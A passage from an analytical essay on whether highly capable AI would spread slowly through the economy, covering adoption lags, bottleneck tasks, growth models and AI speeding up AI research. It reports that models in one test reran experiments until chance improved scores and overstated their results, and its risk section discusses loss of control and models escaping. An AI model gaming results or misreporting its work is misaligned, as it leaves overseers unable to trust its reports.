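New firms could avoid much of this. Second Thoughts mentions nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. How much they matter within ten years depends on how fast they grow. Suppose firms built around AI produce 1 percent of output when highly capable AI arrives. If their share grows by 25 percent a year, it reaches 9 percent after ten years. At 50 percent a year, it reaches 58 percent. In the computer era, firms founded since 1978 took twenty years to reach 42 percent of American payroll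 jobs, and many of them had little to do with computers. Firms staffed by AI could grow faster because they need to recruit far fewer people, but they would still have to win customers, raise money and, in some industries, obtain licences.

Competition could also force established firms to adopt AI. Cotra imagines companies whose human chief executives have to let AI make the decisions because every rival does. Narayanan thinks the economy is moving in that direction, but over decades, with people moving on to whatever AI cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that careless adopters lose out to competitors. Of the four self-driving companies they compare, Waymo was cautious and now leads, Cruise lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits. The sample is small, and the argument is much weaker once AI is as reliable as people, because careful firms would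 then also gain by adopting early.

Cotra also points out that the most conservative adopters determine when AI takes over the last job, but that date is little help in predicting when the first dangerous uses will appear. Output growth depends mostly on the firms between the earliest and the most conservative adopters. A few slow industries would hold back the whole economy only if the others depended on what they produced.

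### Chips, robots and buildings

Even a firm that is eager to use AI needs computers to run it on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to do one person's work would cost about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices, assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Matching the 165 million people in the US labour force would then cost about $2.5 trillion. Goldman Sachs estimates that annual American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, and that increase would pay for the computing in less than four years. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, it would take about 36 years at the same prices.

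They then put AI workers into a simple growth model. Labour has a weight of 70 percent in production, AI workers count as labour, technology does not improve, and society saves a fixed share of output to build more AI workers and machines. Rearranging their result gives

growth = 0.3 × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

where s is the share of output saved and c is the cost of an AI worker in dollars. If s is 20 percent and c is $15,000, growth is 30 percent a year. If c is $150,000, growth is only 6 percent, and allowing for 5 percent annual wear on the equipment cuts that to about 1 percent. So a tenfold uncertainty about the brain separates an explosion from ordinary growth. Cheaper hardware would shift the balance towards fast growth, since Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, a $150,000 AI worker would cost about $9,400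 ten years later.

The calculation assumes that an AI worker can do any job, including physical ones, but leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial spot-welding robot cost about $100,000, according to the calculation's source. Highly capable AI, as defined here, only has to do most cognitive work, so carers, electricians and builders would still be needed until robots improved.

Power stations, chip factories and robot factories also cost more when companies build them quickly. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, includes this as an adjustment cost. Adding I units to a capital stock of K costs I + a × I² / (2K), where a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious extra cost. If a is two years, adding 10 units to a stock of 100 within a year costs 11, and adding 100 costs 200. The formula assumes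 that companies can always build faster by paying more, but permits for a power line may take years regardless of how much a company pays.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that a delay of a few years between investing and having working AI only slightly reduces the growth rate their model eventually reaches. The delay matters more for a ten-year test, because a three-year wait would take up almost a third of it. Research that depends on experiments with people would also take time. Narayanan and Kapoor give drug trials and economic policy as examples, and argue that societies should not let developers scale up such experiments rapidly.

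### Bottleneck tasks

The economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for steps that can ruin or limit a whole result. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which a failed rubber seal destroyed in 1986 although most of the other parts worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay benefits but bring risks forward, because an attacker may need to break only one.

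Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above one, unlimited output of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. If it is below one, it cannot, and bottleneck tasks limit total output. The usual formula is

Y = [average of T^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output and T is the amount of each task done. When σ is 0.5, this becomes Y = 1 / (average of 1/T). Average speed over a journey follows the same rule. If the first half of the journey takes no time at all, the average speed doubles, and no further improvement to that half can raise it again.

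Suppose σ is 0.5, workers are spread evenly over all tasks, and T, the amount done of each task, is 1, so output is also 1. AI then does half the tasks for free and in unlimited quantity. For those tasks 1/T falls to zero, so output becomes 1 / (0.5 × 1) = 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of these has twice as many workers and T rises to 2, so output becomes 1 / (0.5 × 1/2) = 4. If AI does 95 percent of tasks for free, output rises 20-fold if workers stay put and 400-fold if they move.

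If a share f of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) when workers stay in their current tasks, as *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows. When workers move to the tasks that still need people, the factor is (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), as Erdil and Besiroglu show. The table gives the gains for two values of σ. Its last two columns show how many years each gain would have to be spread over to keep total growth at 4 percent a year, assuming the gain arrives evenly and the economy otherwise grows by 2 percent a year.

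| Tasks made free | σ | Output, workers stay put | Output, workers move | Years needed, stay put | Years needed, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 15 | 51 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 36 | 71 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times | 66 | 220 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times | 154 | 309 |

The formula limits how high output can go but doesn't include time. A fourfold gain within ten years would mean growth of about 17 percent a year, while the same gain over a century would leave growth below 4 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the gains might take so long that growth never becomes explosive. Anyone who uses bottlenecks to argue for slow diffusion therefore has to show that the possible gain is small or will arrive late. A gain of 21 percent within ten years would be enough to cross the threshold.

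The formula does suggest that large gains would come late if AI took over tasks gradually. When σ is 0.5 and workers don't switch tasks, making the first 10 percent of tasks free raises output by 11 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. Highly capable AI would skip much of this build-up, because it could do most cognitive work from the start.

The assumption that AI is free is also a strong one, since highly capable AI need not be cheaper than people when it arrives. If AI multiplied the amount done of each automated task by ten instead of making it unlimited, output would rise to 1.8 times its original level rather than 2 times with half of tasks automated, and to 6.9 times rather than 20 times with 95 percent automated. So the cost of AI matters most when few tasks are left for people.

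Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to office work. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, and they suppose that AI does the cognitive half of this work with unlimited productivity. If σ is 0.3 and the displaced workers don't move into physical work, output rises by just under a fifth. Even if the whole gain arrived within ten years, growth would average about 3.8 percent a year, and the world would still count as slow diffusion. If all the displaced workers moved into physical work and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48 percent and growth would be about 6 percent a year. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the speed of retraining could decide whether the world counts as slow diffusion.

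The value of σ matters just as much, and economists disagree about it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, partly because a review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level. They argue that this figure is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also replace labour with capital by changing which tasks machines do. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computers could not easily replace other inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a study that found a range of 0.45 to 0.87, and they consider values below about a third to be outside the usual range.

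Both sides are extrapolating from decades in which machines took over tasks gradually. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 who foresaw how cheap computing would become would have predicted that American growth would stay near 2 percent. That steady growth supports a low σ for computers. AI could differ if it helped people find ways around the remaining bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that firms would aim their research at bottleneck tasks because improving those would pay best, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas raise productivity across all tasks.

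### The assumptions behind three growth models

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, he assumed that firms could profitably use AI for only about 5 percent of tasks in that time, which implies an average saving of about 13 percent.

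That assumption now looks too low. Workers say AI now saves them 2.1 percent of their hours. If they had turned that time into extra output, total factor productivity would be about 1.4 percent higher, twice Acemoglu's limit for the whole decade. But national statistics do not clearly show such a gain.

Others started from Acemoglu's framework and reached larger estimates. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps the framework but widens the range of affected occupations and adds an adoption timeline based on the commercial web and cloud computing. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu leaves out research, where even mild changes could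 double productivity growth. That doubling would only bring growth in output per hour to about the rate of the 1995 to 2004 boom.

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation raises growth by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each did. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. In a simulation using the private business figure, growth reached only 2.5 percent by 2075. With the computer industry figure, growth started at 4.2 percent, passed 6 percent by 2030 and neared 10 percent by 2040, and income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Both simulations set σ at 0.3, so the whole difference comes from how quickly machines improve.

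Their estimate of the first gap depends heavily on an uncertain measure of past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share machines did each year. By this measure, the share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Both simulations also continue past trends, and neither includes a date when AI becomes able to do most cognitive work.

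Critics think the model leaves out what is new about AI. The model's main drag on growth is slow-growing human labour, so Coey would add digital workers that firms can build. Coey would also let AI speed up AI research. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in a version of Jones's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

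In Epoch AI's GATE model, spending on chips and research increases the computing available to train and run AI. More computing for training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more computing for running it supplies more digital workers for each task. Epoch AI sets σ below one, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold output back. By default, displaced workers move to those tasks at once, as in the case above where output quadruples. Epoch AI describes this assumption as relatively aggressive. Users can instead assume that workers never move, as in the case where output doubles. Epoch AI calls that assumption extremely conservative.

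The model's standard version assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task. From then on, society can build more AI workers as well as more machines, so output can keep growing as fast as people reinvest it, apart from limits such as land. The model does not let AI raise productivity in other ways, such as speeding up research outside AI, and this holds growth down. But a single planner makes all the decisions to maximise consumption over time, and does not have to deal with departments protecting their interests, satisfy regulators or retrain staff. GATE is therefore useful for studying how computing and construction limit growth, but much less so for studying the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

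| Model | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity at most 0.66% higher after ten years | AI profitably does about 5% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Growth near 10% by 2040 | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people |
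| Epoch AI's GATE | Depends on the user's settings, with growth speeding up as AI takes over tasks | Enough computing automates every task, and society uses it without hesitation |

None of these models starts with highly capable AI and also gives firms time to adopt it. Combining Jones and Tonetti's office-work example with the adoption curves for earlier technologies does both, roughly. On those curves, full adoption would have to bring a gain of 28 percent to reach the 4 percent threshold if adoption takes ten years, 57 percent if it takes twenty, and 105 percent if it takes thirty.

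| σ | Displaced office workers | Gain from full adoption | Adoption takes 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stay put | 19% | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| 0.3 | Move to physical work | 48% | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| 0.5 | Stay put | 50% | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| 0.5 | Move to physical work | 100% | Fast | Fast | Slow, narrowly |

Eight of the twelve combinations give slow diffusion, but they are not equally likely, so this count is not a probability. The table leaves out robots, extra investment and faster research, all of which would favour fast diffusion, but it also treats cognitive work as free from the start, which exaggerates the early gains. Within these limits, fast diffusion needs quick adoption in almost every case, and quick adoption is not enough if σ is low and displaced workers find no other work.

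## Fast progress inside AI companies while the economy changes slowly

Liability rules, old routines and retraining could hold growth below 4 percent for years after highly capable AI arrives, but they matter much less inside the few companies that build AI. In a 2025 debate with Narayanan, Cotra worried most that companies would use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so the rest of the world would notice little until late and then a great deal at once. Narayanan predicted gradual effects on everyone else, whatever happened inside the companies, and both could be right for a while.

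### How AI speeds up AI research

AI companies improve their models partly by using more chips and partly by improving software, meaning the training methods, data and code that get more ability out of the same chips. Software improvements alone can create a feedback loop. A company uses its current model to write code, prepare data and run experiments, so its researchers can test more ideas and build the next model sooner. That model can do more of the research, and if it also needs less computing for each task, the company can run more copies of it.

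AI systems already do some of the work of developing AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 Sol model carry out post-training, a late stage of development that shapes how a model behaves, on a smaller model called Luna. Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, but that no AI can yet design its successor without human help.

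*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, models this loop formally. It defines "effective compute" as the computing used in the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks. This raises output, which pays for more chips, and speeds up research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster still. Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He counted a task once firms could profitably hand it to AI with less than a year's work adapting their routines, so the estimate covers what AI could do and leaves out most of the diffusion lag.

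Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

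| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 59 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 20 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months |

This calculation leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Many AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. If the chips are fixed, only the labour term grows, and r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to speed up. But if AI also gets better at choosing experiments, researchers learn more from each one, which has the same effect as adding chips. The threshold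 could then fall back towards 1.

### Why adoption is easier inside an AI company

An AI company can adopt AI faster than a hospital, which has to show that an AI is safe before using it on patients. When an experiment at an AI company fails, the company loses some computing time and tries again. The work is already digital, and researchers can often score the results within hours. The engineers who use the tools also build them, so they can change the tools and their routines together, without approval from insurers, licensing boards or customers. Managers also have a strong reason to reorganise quickly, because a company that falls behind its rivals may lose its best staff and investors.

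Chips and the need to check results still limit the pace of research. Someone has to confirm that the AI's results are real, which takes longer if the AI overstates them. Research inside a company can therefore speed up a great deal and still depend on a small number of people.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, using eight research tasks such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same second model wrote the code in every run. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, to do the tasks with the same coding model and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip.

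Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the best of the 20 models, 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

AI has become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of its best answers has improved at the same pace throughout, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts' scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained an invented method. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have called for one. The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the efficiency of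 an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though a drop that size could be chance with so few tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of possible performance at many kinds of judgment. Second Thoughts takes this to mean that AI will not be miraculously good at picking research directions. The TasteVal result is evidence against such a limit in experiment design, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not test choosing which problems to work on.

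*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip). The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. At similar training times, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

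The human method was a hard standard because it was a published success, and many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to match it. But newer models that probably knew the method from their training data still did not fully reproduce its gains, which suggests that they also have difficulty carrying out ideas. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

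The two tests suggest that today's AI can speed up the search for improvements to known methods but has not shown that it can supply the new ideas the search eventually needs. The loop might therefore move quickly for a few years and then slow as the easier improvements run out.

### The speed-up inside Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, studied Anthropic's whole research process for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March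 2024 to October 2025 and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Lorica adds that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

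Tadepalli also disputes AI's share of the acceleration. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain it, but the computing used for experiments is a separate input, and companies have reason to buy more of it when their researchers work faster. If labour and experimental computing grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the acceleration under Greenblatt's equation. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives AI a share of 44 percent, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

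The table combines these estimates. Each entry is the pace that AI alone would produce, where 1 is the old pace. The first entry, for example, is 2^0.8.

| Total pace at Anthropic | AI caused 80% of the speed-up | AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.74 | 1.36 |
| 1.4 times | 1.31 | 1.16 |

If AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.74, a year's progress would take about seven months, compared with just over ten months at a factor of 1.16. Both speedups are much larger than AI's measured effect on national productivity.

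### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that stage, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If that AI were also as cheap and reliable as people, the ten-year test for slow diffusion would start when it arrived.

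Their earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with its most bullish author's settings. This is a reason to doubt the model, METR's estimate or both. Their other methods mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several use data about Anthropic, so they are not independent of one another. The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to 75 percent.

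Jaffe and Sherburn show how much such forecasts depend on a few inputs. Putting their own rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's August model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In a separate economic model of self-improvement, the loop sustained itself across most of the plausible range of one key parameter if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

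Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that ideas do not get much harder to find, which the final scores in TasteVal give some reason to doubt. But even if the forecast is right about what AI can do, AI could still spread slowly through the economy.

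### How slow diffusion could slow AI research

AI companies could run short of money if the economy changes slowly. They pay for chips out of revenue and investment, and firms that gain little from AI will eventually stop increasing their spending on it. Investors had doubts in autumn 2026. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) treats revenue as one predictor of when AI will automate coding, so a stall in revenue should push its forecasts later.

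If Tadepalli is right, money matters more, because more of the acceleration comes from computing. In Greenblatt's equation, halving the computing for experiments slows software progress by 27 percent if research labour stays the same. If AI does all the research and the computing it runs on is also halved, progress slows by half.

AI companies could still earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year in a slow diffusion world if AI mostly replaced things that firms already buy. A fall in share prices would make it more expensive to raise money, but companies would keep the chips they have. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared 2024, 2025 and 2026 and found that AI companies' revenue was still growing faster each year. Weak revenue would slow the loop most if it came soon, while AI still needs large increases in computing to take over more of the research.

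Slow adoption could also slow AI's learning if, as Narayanan argues, AI has to learn many jobs through real use. Cotra replied in 2025 that AI lacked two general abilities, noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples, and that once it had them it would no longer need huge amounts of data from every job.

There is some evidence that the second ability is improving. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou) reports that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten games of a complex board game. But office work often lacks the fixed rules and clear results of a game. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

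Even if Narayanan is right about most jobs, AI companies can teach their systems AI research because they do that research every day. Those systems could then help build better ones, leading to AI that is far better than people at research, coding and hacking but still poor at law or nursing. Such a system could be dangerous even if it doesn't count as highly capable AI and the ten-year test hasn't started.

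### Which harms need wide adoption

People who use AI to cause harm do not wait for regulators, insurers or cautious managers. For each harm, the important factor is how many people or organisations have to use AI before that harm can happen.

| Harm | Who has to use AI | Effect of slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | One attacker | Defenders may be late to adopt protection |
| Biological misuse | One group | Little, since materials and laboratory skill are the main limits |
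| Loss of control over a developer's own systems | The developer | Fewer small failures from which to learn |
| Seizure of power | One government, army or company | Other institutions may be slower to notice and respond |
| Mass job loss | Employers in many industries | Delays it |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most major institutions | Delays it |

Slow diffusion could make cybersecurity worse. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performs about as well at cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A developer that restricts access to a powerful system may therefore give defenders only a few extra months. Narayanan is more optimistic, because defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses and can protect a system in several layers. But that only works if hospitals, utilities and small firms adopt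 the new defences, and they are often the slowest to do so.

Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the world is badly prepared for pandemics even without AI. Cotra asked what should happen if a trial showed that AI could guide school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather screen orders for the necessary materials than pause AI development. He accepted that a pause could be justified if the evidence were strong enough and the pause would keep the technology from attackers. The case for either measure does not depend on how widely AI is used in the economy.

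Loss of control could begin inside a single company. As AI does more of the research, people check less of it, and Epoch AI's test showed that models can present failed research as success. Narayanan argues that developers should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that societies should build up defences against weak systems before strong ones arrive. Building those defences is harder if the strongest systems stay inside the companies that make them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to reject AI they cannot control. That pressure works well on products, but customers never see a system a company uses only for its own research.

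Job losses and loss of human influence require many employers and institutions to hand work or decisions to AI, so slow adoption gives people time to respond. Slow output growth alone may not give them that time.

How reassuring slow economic change is therefore depends on its cause. If AI is expensive or developers restrict access to it, attackers face the same obstacles as everyone else, at least until open-weight models catch up. Liability, staff retraining and departments protecting their budgets hold back firms but not attackers. A shortage of robots and skilled technicians would hinder someone trying to make a biological weapon but not someone breaking into a computer network.

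Growth figures also reveal little about what is happening inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that companies are best placed to measure this. Anthropic let METR study it closely but redacted most of the best evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. An outside observer could therefore see the economy change slowly for years without knowing how close a company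 was to losing control of its AI systems.

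## Turning the evidence into a probability

In a slow diffusion world, developers build highly capable AI, and US output then grows by no more than about 4 percent a year for ten years. The probability that such a world begins by a given date is the chance that highly capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of slow diffusion once it has arrived. If the chance of arrival is 40 percent and the chance of slow diffusion after that is 50 percent, the result is 20 percent. Fast diffusion also gets 20 percent, and the other 60 percent covers futures in which the AI has not arrived by that date.

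Two forecasters can agree on the product while disagreeing sharply about both factors. One might reach 20 percent by multiplying a 25 percent chance of arrival by an 80 percent chance of slow diffusion, and the other by multiplying an 80 percent chance of arrival by a 25 percent chance of slow diffusion. Different evidence should change their minds, since a new result on a hard benchmark bears mostly on arrival and a survey of how firms use AI bears mostly on diffusion.

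### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about the two parts separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest at American think tanks. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts contacted completed it, so those who did may be unusually interested in the subject.

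Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for what AI could do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and manages business projects that last several days, and robots can load the dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people.

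In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human workers. It can do years of research in months or days, run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and work at least as well as any freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper. Robots do housework, fix plumbing and handle the full range of factory work.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how much people use it. A capability counts only if it costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time and is about as reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is therefore close to highly capable AI as defined here, with capable robots added.

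Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. All the groups thought the rapid scenario was the least likely of the three.

### Is 14 percent out of date?

AI has since passed the slow scenario in at least one field, mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. This is closer to the rapid scenario's description of research than to the slow one's. In software, AI often finishes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which puts it somewhere between the slow and moderate scenarios. But the models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work could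 not do its staff's jobs, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about progress in robotics.

If a forecaster now ruled out the slow scenario and kept the economists' other odds in proportion, the probability of the rapid scenario would rise to 14.0 / (47.4 + 14.0), or 23 percent. Ruling out the slow scenario entirely goes too far, because progress in robotics could still be slow. But the calculation ignores that the evidence against the slow scenario makes the rapid one more likely relative to the moderate one.

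Results from another panel point the same way. Karger and colleagues compare their results with those of a larger panel that considered the same scenarios in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario 20 percent, against 10 percent in their own survey. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap may not mean that economists changed their minds.

Forecasters' recent record is another reason to raise the estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months.

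Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 percent for a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. Forecasters were also roughly right on AI research tasks, but they underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Together, these results justify somewhat earlier arrival dates. They are much weaker evidence about economic growth, since a person can underestimate AI's test scores and still be right about how slowly firms reorganise.

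### What the dates 2047 and 2116 measure

The best-known survey of AI researchers appears to contain a forecast of the diffusion lag. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that they would do so at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If that were right, the gap between the dates would mean that researchers expected adoption to take about seventy years.

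Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so both dates are forecasts of what machines could do. The 69 years between them are therefore not an estimate of how long firms would take to use those machines.

The gap is still strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they suspect that the framing of the questions caused them. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking through hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, and some may have considered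 adoption despite the instruction.

Framing also affected the answers to a single question. Half of the respondents named the year when the probability of machines doing every task would reach a given level, and their forecasts implied a 50% chance in 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their forecasts implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

The survey is therefore evidence only about when highly capable AI will arrive, and it is old. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it solved one of these, Navier–Stokes, in three. Doing "every task" is also a stricter standard than doing most cognitive work, and it includes physical jobs such as wiring a house, which the researchers put 17 years away. So 2047 is probably much too late as a median date for highly capable AI.

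### From growth forecasts to the chance of slow diffusion

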